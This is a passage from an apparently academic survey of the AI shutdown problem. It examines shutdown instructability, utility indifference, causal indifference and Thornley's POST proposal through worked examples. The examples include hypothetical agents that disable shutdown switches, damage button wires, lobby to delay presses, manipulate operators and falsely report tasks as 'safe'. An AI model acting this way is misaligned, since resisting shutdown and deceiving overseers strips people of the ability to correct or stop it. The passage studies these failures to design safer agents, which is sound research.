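Shutdown instructability covers much of the informal account of corrigibility. A shutdown request has to result in actual shutdown, so the agent must keep the shutdown mechanism working and make sure that its subagents stop too. Manipulation is harder to cover. Carey and Everitt argue that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown through threats, deception or withholding information, but this seems too strong. In the 30% case, the agent avoids shutdown on every bad task by reporting "safe" and still meets all three conditions. The conditions exclude such deception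 only when it leads the human to continue even though shutdown would be better on average, given what she has seen.

They acknowledge that an agent could manipulate people in other ways if it did enough good at the same time. It might cure cancer while manipulating its overseer into giving it more computing power. It might even manipulate her into being vigilant.

Soares and colleagues' informal criteria forbid *attempts* to manipulate or deceive, which concern the agent's intentions. Carey and Everitt's conditions concern only behaviour and its consequences, so a tester can check them without access to the agent's internals, but must know what the human saw and what would have been better for her.

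The definition in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) lets an agent resist shutdown for a while, or improperly influence the decision, as long as it shuts down later. Carey and Everitt's obedience and vigilance conditions rule out such resistance and limit such influence. Thorstad drops the usual ban on causing shutdown requests, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage a request. Carey and Everitt's conditions also lack this ban, since a vigilant human may ask for shutdown more often than she needs to.

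### Agents that stop without a request

Constant supervision is often impractical, so Carey and Everitt also define an agent that stops when it should, whatever the human asks. A policy is *shutdown aligned* if, for every x that can occur,

E[U | x] < E[U₀ | x] implies P(S = 0 | x) = 1.

Shutdown alignment is the vigilance condition with the agent's shutdown in place of the human's request. Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned. A policy that is shutdown aligned and cautious is beneficial, by the same proof as before.

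The reverse doesn't hold, because a chatbot can be shutdown aligned but disobedient. Suppose the chatbot manipulates the user into making the wrong request and then does the opposite of what she asks. The two reversals cancel out, so it stops exactly when she dislikes the conversation. She gets 1/2 on average, the same as from an obedient chatbot that doesn't manipulate her.

Disobedience can even raise the human's payoff. When 40% of cases are bad, the human who knows that the report is empty always asks for shutdown. An agent that shared her goal and saw the conditions would ignore her in the good cases and stop in the bad ones, which would earn her 6 instead of 0. She would then depend entirely on the agent being right about the conditions and her goal.

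If the agent is less certain, it needs the human's instructions. Carey and Everitt's Theorem 10 covers a cautious, shutdown aligned agent that controls its own shutdown and doesn't always shut down. It also assumes that whenever the human may have asked for shutdown, or may have failed to ask when she should have, the agent can't rule out that shutdown is better. If the agent carried on in such a case, it would sometimes do so when it should have stopped, so it wouldn't be aligned. It must therefore ensure vigilance and obey the requests that arise. The theorem doesn't apply to the chatbot that reverses requests, because that chatbot can work out exactly what the user wants.

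### When the human changes her mind

A shutdown-aligned agent may serve the human well only as long as her values stay the same. In 2020 Alexander Turner proposed *non-obstruction*, a test of control based on whether people could still get what they wanted if their values were different. Michael Dennis suggested that corrigibility might be the only way to pass this test.

In Carey and Everitt's version, a change of mind alters the human's utility function and may alter her requests. A policy is non-obstructive for a set of such changes if E[U] ≥ E[U₀] after each one. Suppose the chatbot user stops caring about the conversation and only wants the chatbot to do as she says, so that obedience is worth 1 and disobedience −1. Her requests follow the same pattern as before. Shutting down regardless of her request would then be worth 0 on average, because she asks for shutdown half the time.

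| Chatbot policy | Obedient | Ensures vigilance | Original value | Value if she just wants obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone, obey | Yes | Yes | 1/2 | 1 |
| Manipulate her, obey | Yes | No | −1/2 | 1 |
| Manipulate her, do the opposite | No | Yes | 1/2 | −1 |
| Leave her alone, do the opposite | No | Yes | −1/2 | −1 |

The policy in the third row ensures vigilance in the formal sense because the chatbot stops by itself whenever continuing would be worse, so the user never fails to make a needed request. But after she changes her mind, this policy does worse than shutdown. Only the first policy does at least as well as shutdown in both columns.

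Theorem 14 generalises this. A change of mind is *vigilance-preserving* if the human remains vigilant wherever she was vigilant before. The theorem states that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every vigilance-preserving change. The proof that obedience and vigilance imply non-obstruction reuses the inequality E[U] ≥ E[U₀] from Proposition 6. The proof of the converse constructs a change of mind under which a policy that lacks either property does worse than shutdown. If the agent would ignore some request, the human is changed to make that request, and ignoring it incurs a penalty α. If she sometimes fails to ask for shutdown when she should, the penalty applies in those cases. In both cases, the policy does worse than shutdown when α is large enough.

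The theorem does not require caution, so the agent that has made itself indispensable to the hospital can be non-obstructive, because continuing at −10 is still better than shutdown at −50.

The restriction to vigilance-preserving changes excludes many of the cases in which poor observation does harm. In the earlier example, a human trusts the "safe" report when 30% of cases are bad. If she comes to care more about accidents, so that a bad case is worth −30 to her, continuing is worth 7 − 9 = −2, but she still believes the report and lets the agent run. She is no longer vigilant after this change, so Theorem 14 doesn't cover it. The theorem does cover the same change in a human who knows that the report is uninformative and responds by asking for shutdown.

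Carey and Everitt take the theorem to justify requiring obedience and vigilance with probability 1, because any lapse leaves some world in which the human suffers. But that argument depends on letting α grow without limit. Suppose instead that continuing is never worse than shutdown by more than L, and that the human's observations determine her request. If lapses in vigilance and disobeyed requests have a combined probability of ε, the proof of Proposition 6 still gives

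E[U] ≥ E[U₀] − εL.

For example, Biyani and colleagues found a 1.4% rate of non-compliance in developer sessions. At that rate, the guaranteed average falls by at most 1.4 if ignoring a request never loses more than L = 100. Where a single mistake could be catastrophic, L is so large that the bound guarantees little.

### Assistance-game agents that know what the human knows

Proposition 18 states that an optimal agent in an assistance game is shutdown aligned under four conditions:

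- Its observations reveal the human's values.
- It controls whether it shuts down.
- The human never asks for shutdown when continuing would be better.
- It has observed everything that the human has, apart from her values.

In the proof, the agent works out what a vigilant human would ask for, given her values and observations. If she would ask for shutdown, then shutdown is better, so the agent stops. The agent can't work this out if it is missing part of what she knows.

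Suppose an agent is preparing an order when the client phones the user to cancel it. The cancellation changes the task's value from +10 to −20, but the agent doesn't hear the call. If the user forgets to stop the agent, it carries on, though it would have stopped if it had heard the call. If the third condition fails too, the agent may carry on even when the user asks it to stop. Suppose it puts the chance of a cancellation at 4%, and knows that the user always asks it to stop after a cancellation but also asks by mistake 10% of the time when there hasn't been one. After a request, it puts the chance of a cancellation at 0.04/0.136, or about 29%. Continuing then has an expected value of about 1.2, so the agent ignores the request.

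The first and fourth conditions together give the agent all the relevant information the human has. Garber and colleagues showed that such an agent never needs to wait for the human's decision. Proposition 18 therefore guarantees good shutdown behaviour mainly where the human's instructions are unnecessary. This is of little help to someone who wants a shutdown button in case the agent is wrong.

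Carey and Everitt also give an example in which the agent may be wrong about how the human's reports arise. An operator wants one of three actions and tells the agent which. The agent can manipulate her first, which may or may not scramble her report in a predictable way. If the agent's beliefs about the scrambling are correct, it can decode the report and earn slightly more than 2/3. If they are wrong, it earns −2/3. An agent that doesn't manipulate her and does what she says earns 2/3 without having to know how manipulation would affect her.

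### An algorithm that needs the human's utility function

Utility indifference can also produce shutdown instructable behaviour, but only on the assumption that an indifferent agent leaves the human vigilant. Carey and Everitt therefore propose imposing obedience, vigilance and caution directly. Their algorithm chooses the policy that maximises some reward R among those that meet all three constraints, so if any such policy exists, the one it returns is shutdown instructable.

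To check the constraints, the algorithm needs a model of what the human will see and how she will respond under every possible policy. It also needs her utility function U, which appears in the definitions of both vigilance and caution, and Carey and Everitt recognise this difficulty. A designer who had U could build an agent to maximise it, and would then have much less need for a shutdown button. Corrigibility is also meant to protect people when the agent's utility function is wrong.

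An error in U causes errors in the constraints. Suppose 40% of cases are bad and the algorithm counts each as −10 instead of −20. It then calculates that continuing after an empty "safe" report is worth 6 − 4 = 2 per task to the trusting human, when she actually loses 2. It therefore classifies her as vigilant and accepts the policy.

Approximations might avoid the need for U. Carey and Everitt suggest that AI advisers could debate a plan's merits, developers could train an agent to spell out its plan's consequences, and interpretability tools could help detect lies. They also suggest encouraging caution with penalties that favour small or reversible effects. They expect that some existing methods would not ensure vigilance with probability 1.

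Obedience doesn't depend on the human's values, but it does require a definition of shutdown. Cutting the power is enough for a simple machine, but it could be dangerous for a system that runs an electricity network and useless against one that has passed its work to other agents. Carey and Everitt want shutdown to mean that the agent stops influencing the world and responsibly hands back control.

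Carey (2024) writes in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that the field still needs a theory of how to assure vigilance, and in particular how to give an AI system an incentive to tell its overseer everything she needs to know. The three constraints don't create that incentive by themselves. If 30% of cases are bad and R rewards completed tasks, an agent that always reports "safe" satisfies every constraint and completes more tasks than one that tells the truth.

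## Utility indifference and the press signal

Utility indifference removes an agent's reason to resist shutdown by compensating it for the value it would lose. When the shutdown command comes, the agent's objective credits it with as much value as it expected to earn without the command. Unlike the constrained algorithm of Carey and Everitt, this method doesn't require the designer to know the human's utility function. In the best-known version, the agent's observations trigger the compensation.

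### The compensating payment

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint of defection. An AI with utility function u would normally try to take control of the explosives. Armstrong's remedy is to have a chance event X, such as a quantum measurement, set them off, and to adjust u in the worlds where that happens. Take all the worlds that share one history up to X. Let U₁ be the average utility of those where X sets off the explosives, and U₀ the average of those where it doesn't. In the first group, the new utility of a world w is

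v(w) = u(w) − U₁ + U₀,

and in the second it is still u(w). Both groups now have the average U₀, so before the event the agent gains nothing by changing the odds. After the event, however, the payment is a constant. The agent then prefers any world in which the explosives fail, so they have to go off before it can react.

Soares and colleagues replaced the explosion with a change of goal. Their agent maximises its normal utility U_N unless its observation is in the set Press, in which case it maximises the shutdown utility U_S plus a correcting term f(a₁) that depends on its first action.

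A fixed reward for being shut down would work only while circumstances stayed the same. Without a reward, the parcel robot expected 70 if it left the switch alone and 95 if it disabled it. Shutdown has a 30% chance of happening, so a reward of 90 raises the value of leaving the switch alone to 70 + 27 = 97, and the robot does that. If its round then grows to 200 parcels, leaving the switch alone is worth 167 and disabling it is worth 195, so the robot disables it. A reward of 120 on the original round would make the robot press the button itself.

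Soares and colleagues therefore have the agent calculate the payment from its own expectations:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no Press; a₁] − E[U_S | Press; a₁].

If a press comes, the agent expects E[U_S | Press; a₁] + f(a₁), which equals E[U_N | no Press; a₁]. That is also what it expects if no press comes, so the probability of a press drops out:

E[U; a₁] = E[U_N | no Press; a₁].

The parcel robot now expects 100 if it leaves the switch alone, whether or not anyone presses it, and 95 if it disables the switch. Since f doesn't depend on the second action, an agent that has observed a press chooses the action that maximizes U_S, so it shuts down.

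### What the agent counts as a press

Each step of that proof depends on the press signal, not on whether the programmers press the button. If the wire from the button breaks, a press no longer produces an observation in Press, so the agent keeps maximising U_N and the theorem still holds.

The agent also has no reason to repair the wire. A repair changes only the probability of a press signal, which doesn't affect the agent's expected utility. If the repair takes as long as one delivery, the parcel robot expects 99 if it makes the repair and 100 if it doesn't. This violates the informal requirement that a corrigible agent repair a broken shutdown button or at least report it.

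The argument assumes that button presses are unrelated to how well things are going according to U_N. When they are related, the agent has a reason to "manage the news". Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that only watches expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, then no press means heads and it expects 10, so it builds the arm.

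The same reasoning gives the agent a reason to tamper with the wire or repair it. Suppose the programmers press on heads, because the flawed U_N rewards an outcome that is bad for them. With a perfect wire, no signal means tails, and the agent expects 0. If the wire loses half the presses, a third of the cases with no signal are heads, and the agent expects 3.33, so it would give up some utility to damage a working wire. If the programmers press on tails instead, the faulty wire lowers the agent's expectation from 10 to 6.67, and the agent would give up some utility to repair it. The agent therefore protects the wire when the programmers press in response to outcomes that U_N scores low, and degrades it when they press in response to outcomes that U_N scores high, which is when they most need the button.

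Machines that the agent builds have the same problem as the wire. If the agent writes the software for a fleet of construction vehicles, it won't give up any U_N, however little, to make them halt when someone presses the button. Vehicles that ignore the button lower E[U_S | Press; a₁], but f subtracts that same quantity, so the loss cancels. The article *utility indifference* reports that an argument by Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, two of Soares's co-authors, has led people to consider a similar version flawed because its correcting term contains a negated utility function.

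Very small incentives can also determine what an indifferent agent does. Carey tested a naive version of indifference that rewards the agent only once it has reached the place where the switch works. A faulty agent went there if the detour around it carried a slight penalty, but took the detour if it brought a slight gain, for instance from reusing the button's parts.

### Holtman's factory and input terminal

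Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, extended the construction to agents that act many times. A simulated agent runs a factory and earns 2 points per petrol car and 1 per electric car. After the sixth step, the public presses a button that changes the value of a petrol car to −2. The agent can divert some production into lobbying for a later press. Without a correcting term it lobbies, and with enough influence it puts off the press for the whole run. With a term that compensates for the value lost when the button is pressed, it does not lobby at any of the five levels of influence shown. But it presses or disables the button itself if doing so raises that step's production by 1%.

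This agent knows everything about its world, and Holtman assumes that its sensors, including the one for the button, always report correctly. The paper treats fooled sensors as an important problem outside its scope.

The corrected agent plans as if no press will come, so it lets equipment break down if it would need that equipment only after a press. Holtman adds a large penalty for this, and the agent then gives up one car to save its electric-car line. But the penalty wouldn't make the agent repair the button's wire. The penalty depends on how much an agent that already had the post-press goal could achieve, and such an agent no longer needs the signal.

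Another of Holtman's designs accounts for a broken link to the agent. A control centre keeps sending the agent signed permission to pursue its normal goal, and the agent treats a missing message as a press, so a broken link stops the agent instead of leaving it running with no way to stop it. An agent that stole the signing key could still forge permission, so Holtman wants to ensure that stealing the key would leave the agent worse off.

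*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) replaces the button with a terminal through which people can upload a new reward function. The basic agent has "perfect knowledge of the current world state", but its input signal is sure to match the last upload only while the terminal is intact. The agent's indifference covers only the digital copies of the signal inside its processor. The physical terminal counts as part of the rest of the world, so the agent might dismantle it for spare parts.

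Even with a working terminal, the agent sometimes lobbied. In one simulated world, people attack the factory if it keeps building petrol cars after an upload. The compensating utility equals the value of a future in which the agent ignores the upload. Because that future includes the attack, the compensation is too small to make up for what the agent loses, and at moderate levels of influence the agent lobbied to delay the upload.

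### Rewarding the agent for heeding the command itself

An obvious alternative is to make the agent's objective depend on whether someone gave a command, and to treat the signal as evidence of that. Suppose continuing is worth 100 if nobody gave a command and −1000 if somebody did, while shutting down is worth 0. An agent that thinks a command was given with probability p expects

100(1 − p) − 1000p = 100 − 1100p

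from continuing. It shuts down only if p is above 1/11, or about 9%.

Suppose the agent's receiver picks up 90% of commands and gives a false alarm in 2% of cases without one. If commands come in 5% of cases, a signal raises p to 70% and silence lowers it to 0.5%, so the agent stops after a signal and carries on after silence. If commands come in one case in a thousand, a signal raises p only to 4.3%, and the agent carries on. Given these payoffs, carrying on is the right choice because most signals are then false alarms, but an operator whose real command was ignored would be unlikely to call the agent corrigible. The agent of Soares and colleagues would stop at every signal, including false and forged ones.

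An agent that cares about the command has a reason to keep its receiver working, but it also has a reason to discourage commands, because they lower its expected utility. Compensating the agent for this loss can remove its reason to discourage commands, but that also removes its reason to keep the receiver working. The table is based on the assumptions that commands come in 5% of cases and that the agent acts on the signal.

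| Payment if a command was given | Expected value, no command | Expected value, command | Gain from never missing a command |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | −100 | 5 |
| 100 | 98 | 0 | 5 |
| 198, recalculated if the receiver changes | 98 | 98 | 0 |

A payment of 100 would be enough if the receiver were perfect, but this one misses some commands. The agent loses 1000 each time that happens, so with a payment of 100 it prefers that no command be given. A payment of 198 makes it indifferent. If the receiver then stopped missing commands and the payment stayed at 198, the agent would expect 198 with a command and 98 without, and would try to provoke one. To keep the agent indifferent, the payment has to fall as the receiver improves, which cancels the agent's gain from catching more commands.

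### Events that the agent cannot influence

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses a partially observable process, so the agent doesn't see the state. The paper represents each event by the probability that it happened, given a complete history of actions and observations. An event is *unriggable* if the expected value of this probability, starting from any partial history, is the same under every policy. A reward can safely depend on such an event because the agent can't make it more or less likely. A shutdown command is usually riggable, so the problem is to find an unriggable substitute.

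Their example is a robot at a concert where half the customers are old enough to drink. A customer's looks suggest the right age group two times in three. At the door, the robot gives a wristband, withholds it, or asks for ID, and asking lowers its reward by 1. A human then checks 1% of customers, corrects any wrong decision, and subtracts 1 from the robot's reward for each error. Later, at the bar, the robot gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one.

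| Wristbands go to | Expected fine | Expected reward at the bar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who look old enough | 1/300 | 1/2 | 149/300 |
| Everyone | 1/200 | 199/200 | 99/100 |

The robot therefore gives everyone a wristband. It ends up serving 99% of the minors, instead of 33% if it had gone by looks.

One solution, the *policy counterfactual*, bases the bar reward on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had asked everyone for ID. That depends only on the customer's age, which the robot can't change, so the robot gives wristbands and drinks to the people it believes are old enough. This solution is less suitable for a shutdown button, because the agent would respond to the command people would have given if it had followed some default policy, and might ignore the one they actually gave. So Armstrong and O'Rourke don't recommend it where people need real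 control.

Under the *causal counterfactual*, the real event still determines the robot's reward. The robot now earns 1 for serving a customer whom the human checked and found old enough, loses 1 for serving one she found too young, and earns nothing for serving one she didn't check. The human corrects the wristband of everyone she checks, so a false wristband never earns the robot anything. At the bar, no customer with a wristband has failed the check, and everyone who passed has one. The robot therefore serves exactly the customers with wristbands, and it hands out wristbands by looks because that keeps the fines low.

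This works only because the robot's view is limited. If it could see that nobody had checked a customer, as is the case for 99% of them, it would know that serving her brings neither reward nor loss, and it would have no reason to respect her wristband. Armstrong and O'Rourke rule this out by requiring that no history let the agent exclude both rewarded events. A better sensor on the agent could therefore break the guarantee, which is unusual in this literature.

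Giving an agent a constant reward whenever some event happens makes it behave as if that event were impossible, provided the agent can't influence the event's probability. For example, a robot that gets zero reward whenever no human checks the customer acts as if a check were certain.

By the theorem about the causal counterfactual, the agent will switch to the second goal once it is certain that the event has happened. With the noisy receiver, a signal makes a command 70% likely, so the theorem doesn't determine what the agent does. A designer could define the event as the signal's arrival, of which the agent would be certain, but the guarantee would again concern the signal rather than the command.

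### Indifference inside a wrong model

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true model of its world. If the agent's model differs from the true one, they tell designers to carry out all calculations in the agent's model, because indifference is an equality between two of the agent's own expectations. Suppose the parcel robot would make 100 deliveries but expects to make 150. A compensatory reward of 100, which is correct under the true model, leaves the robot expecting 50 less if someone presses the button, so it has a reason to prevent a press. A reward of 150 removes that reason.

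The agent then expects no gain from influencing what it takes to be the command. That rules out deliberate attempts to influence it for gain, even by an agent with badly mistaken beliefs, but it doesn't ensure that the agent recognises a command. Suppose commands come in 5% of cases and the agent wrongly believes that its receiver gives a false alarm half the time instead of 2% of the time. After a signal, it puts the chance of a command at 8.7%, just below the threshold of 1/11, so it continues. The true chance is 70%, and the true expected value of continuing is −673. A payment calculated from the agent's own model still makes it completely indifferent to whether anyone gives a command.

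It also doesn't prevent the agent from influencing the human's decision. Suppose soothing reports are slightly quicker to write than frank ones and also make an operator less likely to ask for shutdown. If the agent's model leaves out the effect on shutdown requests, those requests count as unriggable in the model, and the agent writes soothing reports to save time. The agent isn't trying to manipulate the operator, but she still asks for shutdown less often.

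Holtman's 2020 paper contains a proved case of this gap. Its learning agent has limited sensors and keeps a belief about the state of the world, but still receives the terminal's signals directly. The agent learns a model to predict its surroundings, and its designers build the requirements for indifference into the model's form. The agent is therefore indifferent to who controls the terminal from the moment someone switches it on, however little it has learned. Holtman points out that it stays indifferent even if the real terminal scrambles or omits one of the two signals that the proof uses. The property is unusually robust, but only because it concerns the agent's internal calculations and not whether people's instructions get through.

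### Causal indifference

Jessica Taylor's causal indifference, proposed in 2016, drops the compensating payment. The agent evaluates each policy in two imagined worlds, one where an intervention makes the human request shutdown and one where an intervention makes her not request it. As Carey and Everitt formalise it, the agent maximises

E[R_N | do(no request)] + E[R_S | do(request)],

where R_N is its normal reward and R_S its shutdown reward. The designer sets the weights of the two worlds, so the agent gains nothing by making a request more or less likely. It does gain by preparing for both. It avoids building machines that ignore shutdown, since they would do badly in the second world. The coin no longer tempts it either, because an intervention on the button carries no news about how the coin landed.

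Causal indifference also resolves the conflict over the receiver. Suppose the two worlds have weights of 95% and 5%, and failing to shut down after a request lowers the shutdown reward by 1000. With the noisy receiver, the agent's score is 0.95 · 98 − 0.05 · 100 = 88.1. If the receiver never missed a request, the score would be 93.1, so the agent would give up as much as 5 points to repair it and still have no reason to discourage requests. However, the designer has to apply the intervention to the human's request. If the intervention sets the received signal instead, the receiver's faults affect neither imagined world, and the agent again has no reason to fix them.

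### When indifference makes an agent shutdown instructable

Carey and Everitt worked out when each method makes an agent shutdown instructable, which means that the agent is obedient, cautious and sure to keep the human vigilant. In both results, the shutdown reward is a penalty of k for failing to shut down.

Proposition 16 covers utility indifference, with a payment that depends on the human's request. It has four conditions:

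- The human is vigilant under every policy whose first action is best for the normal reward, given that no request comes.
- After any such first action, the agent can still obey the requests that arise.
- Under every policy, the human might ask for shutdown and might not.
- Under every policy, shutting down does no harm on average.

For a suitable k, the agent is then shutdown instructable, except that it is guaranteed to obey only the requests that actually arise. The third condition is stronger than it looks because it excludes by assumption any policy that makes a request impossible, such as locking the operator out. The condition is needed because the compensating term uses averages over cases with and without a request, and an average over cases that never happen is undefined. Armstrong had warned that an agent that became certain of the outcome of X might divide zero by zero.

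Proposition 17 covers causal indifference and assumes less. It shows that the agent is fully shutdown instructable if some obedient policy exists and if, for every sufficiently large k, the policies that the method selects keep the human vigilant and make shutdown harmless on average.

Both proofs make k so large that no gain in normal reward could make up for any chance of disobedience. With a noisy receiver, an agent that continues after silence will sometimes miss a request, so the only policy that always obeys is to shut down every time. The agent adopts this policy once k exceeds 18,620 with weights of 95% and 5%, or 980 with equal weights. Proposition 17 can still hold, but the agent never does any work. A smaller k gives a useful agent that misses one request in ten.

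Both propositions depend mainly on the condition that the human stays vigilant. Carey and Everitt call this a bridging assumption for utility indifference and say that causal indifference relies on it too. The condition fails in their counterexample. An operator is equally likely to want shutdown or not, and if left alone she asks for it exactly when she wants it. Manipulation raises the agent's normal reward and sometimes stops her from asking when she should. Utility-indifferent and causally indifferent agents both manipulate her and then obey whatever she says. She gets −1/4 on average, whereas shutdown would have given her 0.

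The agent in this example manipulates the operator for some benefit other than avoiding shutdown, and indifference gives it no reason to care how that affects her requests. The agent that always reports "safe" could arise in the same way. If checking the conditions takes a little time that it could spend on the task, an indifferent agent skips the check and sends the report anyway. An operator who can see the conditions herself would stop the bad tasks regardless of the report, so the vigilance condition is most plausible where she has a source of information that the agent's work doesn't affect.

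## Goals designed to give the agent no stake in shutdown

Utility indifference compensates an agent for what it would lose by shutting down. Two later proposals use goals designed to give the agent nothing to lose. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes removing some of the agent's preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) proposes rewarding the agent as if it could refuse any shutdown order.

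### Three theorems about the shutdown button

Thornley's proposal is a response to three theorems from 2024 about when a capable agent will care about its shutdown button. In the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. These actions affect only the probability of a press, and a press stops the agent immediately.

The first theorem states that an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects after one. It has six premises:

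- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a higher chance of A and a lower chance of B.
- Shifting probability between outcomes it likes equally doesn't change how much it likes a gamble.
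- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It doesn't mind, for its own sake, having tried to manipulate the button.

Because the agent thinks ahead, it treats each action as a gamble on whether the button is pressed. By the third premise, it picks the action most likely to lead to the outcome it prefers.

The second theorem shows that useful agents will often have such a preference. It assumes that preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose the parcel robot prefers delivering 100 parcels to delivering 99. If it were indifferent between shutdown and each of these, transitivity would make it indifferent between 100 parcels and 99. It must therefore have a preference between shutdown and at least one of them.

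According to the third theorem, an agent that will sacrifice something now for a larger gain later will also sacrifice something now to influence a later press of the shutdown button, and a more patient agent will sacrifice more.

The probabilities in these theorems are the agent's own beliefs, so the proofs don't require the agent to observe the state. They do assume that a press of the shutdown button always reaches the agent and stops it.

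To rule out manipulation of the button, a designer has to make at least one premise false. Training the agent to dislike manipulating the button would make the sixth premise false, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident that this dislike was strong and general enough, and proposes giving up completeness instead.

### What changes when someone asks

Thorstad argues that the theorems don't establish the difficulty that matters for existential risk. On this view, the shutdown problem depends on the circumstances, and the important circumstances are those where letting the agent keep running would lead to catastrophe. The task is to design a competent agent that, in those circumstances, shuts down when asked and doesn't try to prevent the request.

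The first theorem's model doesn't include a human request for shutdown. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that would rather eat what is in its mouth, but prefers to drop it once told to. Thorstad therefore adds an earlier stage to the model, in which a human may ask for shutdown. An agent that cares about human wishes will take such a request as evidence of danger. It will also mind manipulating the button after the request, so the sixth premise no longer holds.

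Thornley argues that nobody can yet ensure that agents always do what people want, so a safeguard should work even if training has produced the wrong goal. Thorstad replies that an agent that isn't fully aligned can still heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe. The theorems alone don't show that such an agent would ignore the warning.

Thorstad seems right about that, but the added stage covers only what happens after a request arrives. An agent that would obey a request may still prefer not to receive one, and may control what the human sees to prevent one. The request is also weak evidence if the human knows much less about the situation than the agent does.

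### Preferences only between trajectories of equal length

A *trajectory* is a full sequence of states and actions, and its length is the time until shutdown. Thornley proposes training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. Such an agent can prefer delivering 100 parcels in a day to delivering 99 in a day, but has no preference between a day's work and an hour's work. By Thornley's definition, an agent prefers A to B if it always chooses A, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

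Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. If the robot were indifferent between immediate shutdown and a day with 100 parcels, it would prefer a day with 101 to shutdown. A POST agent would still have no preference. Its preferences are incomplete, so the argument for the second theorem fails for it.

An agent that chose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown would be dangerous. Thornley responds that, outside simple training environments, every action leaves some chance of shutdown at every time. A competent agent with no preference between outcomes won't give anything up to change their odds, just as someone who likes every ice cream flavour equally won't bribe the seller to bias a wheel that picks one. With POST extended to gambles, this gives *Neutrality*, the condition that if two actions leave the same lengths possible, and one is better for some length and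 no worse for any other, the agent chooses that one.

Suppose the parcel robot thinks that even a disabled switch might still shut it down. If it is shut down before it sets out, it delivers nothing whether or not it disabled the switch. If it works the full day, it delivers 100 parcels if it left the switch alone and 95 if it disabled it. It therefore leaves the switch alone, although disabling it would raise the expected number of deliveries from 70 to almost 95.

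This holds only if resisting shutdown sets the agent back in pursuing its goal. Thornley thinks it nearly always does, because resisting takes time or energy that the agent could have used for that goal.

Neutrality doesn't settle cases where one action is better if shutdown comes early and another is better if it comes late. With some further premises, including standard axioms of expected utility for each length, Thornley derives a stronger condition, *Neutrality+*. For each possible length l, let u_l(X) be the expected utility of action X given that length. The agent chooses X over Y if

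Σₗ u_l(X) > Σₗ u_l(Y).

Suppose one action earns $1 now, while another earns nothing now but $3 in the next step if the agent is still running. The actions earn $1 and $0 if shutdown comes before the next step, and $1 and $3 if it comes later. The agent adds each action's earnings across these two cases, getting $2 for the first action and $3 for the second, so it chooses the second. A designer can give some shutdown times more weight by rescaling the utilities for those times. The agent then behaves as if shutdown had a fixed probability at each time that its actions could not change.

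### What a neutral agent needs to believe

The formula contains no probabilities of shutdown, so errors in those probabilities do no harm. A neutral agent leaves its switch alone whether it puts the chance of shutdown at 3% or 90%. Utility indifference, by contrast, needs a correction term that matches the agent's own expectations. But a neutral agent also ignores correct information about timing, so it still invests for next year even if it learns that shutdown will almost certainly come tonight.

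The agent has to believe that every trajectory length remains possible. If the robot became certain that a disabled switch could never work, Neutrality would no longer apply. POST would leave it with no preference between disabling the switch and leaving it alone, so it might disable the switch at random. Thornley argues that competent agents avoid such certainty because no later evidence could correct it. It is less clear whether a trained network would distinguish a chance of one in a billion from zero.

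Hudson objects that the agent treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed. Suppose an agent can spend its last minute on a clean handover, worth 1 if shutdown works, or on acquiring computers, worth 10 if shutdown fails. With equal weights, Neutrality+ favours acquiring the computers even if shutdown fails only one time in a million.

The agent may also treat its own survival as evidence. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that allows shutdown makes 1 paperclip if shutdown comes early and 3 if it comes late. An agent that resists makes none if shutdown comes early, but if it survives, it concludes that it is powerful and expects to make 10. If the agent weights the early and late cases equally, allowing shutdown totals 4 and resisting totals 10, so it resists.

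Thornley expects such an agent to use as few resources as possible to resist. In a fuller version of the example, this raises its chance of survival by only 0.01 percentage points. Hiding the attempt would usually take more resources, so people could notice it and intervene. Thornley gives a similar reply about "managing the news", which neutral agents can also have an incentive to do. The reply works only if people are watching and concealment isn't the option that takes the fewest resources.

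### Unclear commands and uninformed humans

Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a specific signal. A neutral robot then has a reason to avoid being hit by a car, because a crash doesn't count as shutdown and so doesn't change the trajectory's length. But under this definition Neutrality, like utility indifference, concerns only the press signal.

A neutral agent therefore won't use resources to repair a broken wire from the button or to cut a working one, since either would only change when the signal is likely to arrive. If a command arrives too garbled to count as the signal, stopping would mean delivering fewer parcels, however long the agent runs before shutdown. So the agent keeps working even if it thinks the command is probably genuine, unless its other preferences include obeying probable commands.

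A neutral agent won't give anything up to hide misconduct just to avoid shutdown, but it also won't do so to help the human make a better-informed shutdown decision. Like an indifferent agent, it will skip a check and report "safe" anyway if that leaves more time for its task.

Thornley acknowledges a related problem, recklessness. Suppose an agent can earn $1 legally, with a 1% chance of shutdown at the next step, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of shutdown. If it survives, it earns another $100. Stealing yields $1 more whether or not the agent is shut down, so a neutral agent steals, although this lowers the expected total from $100 to $3. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to avoid theft, which requires someone to notice the theft.

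### Training agents to be neutral

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins in a small grid. A button in the grid delayed shutdown, so the agents could choose between short and long trajectories. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks and new grids. They trained on 976 grids and tested on 200 others, none of which was a rotated or reflected copy of a training grid.

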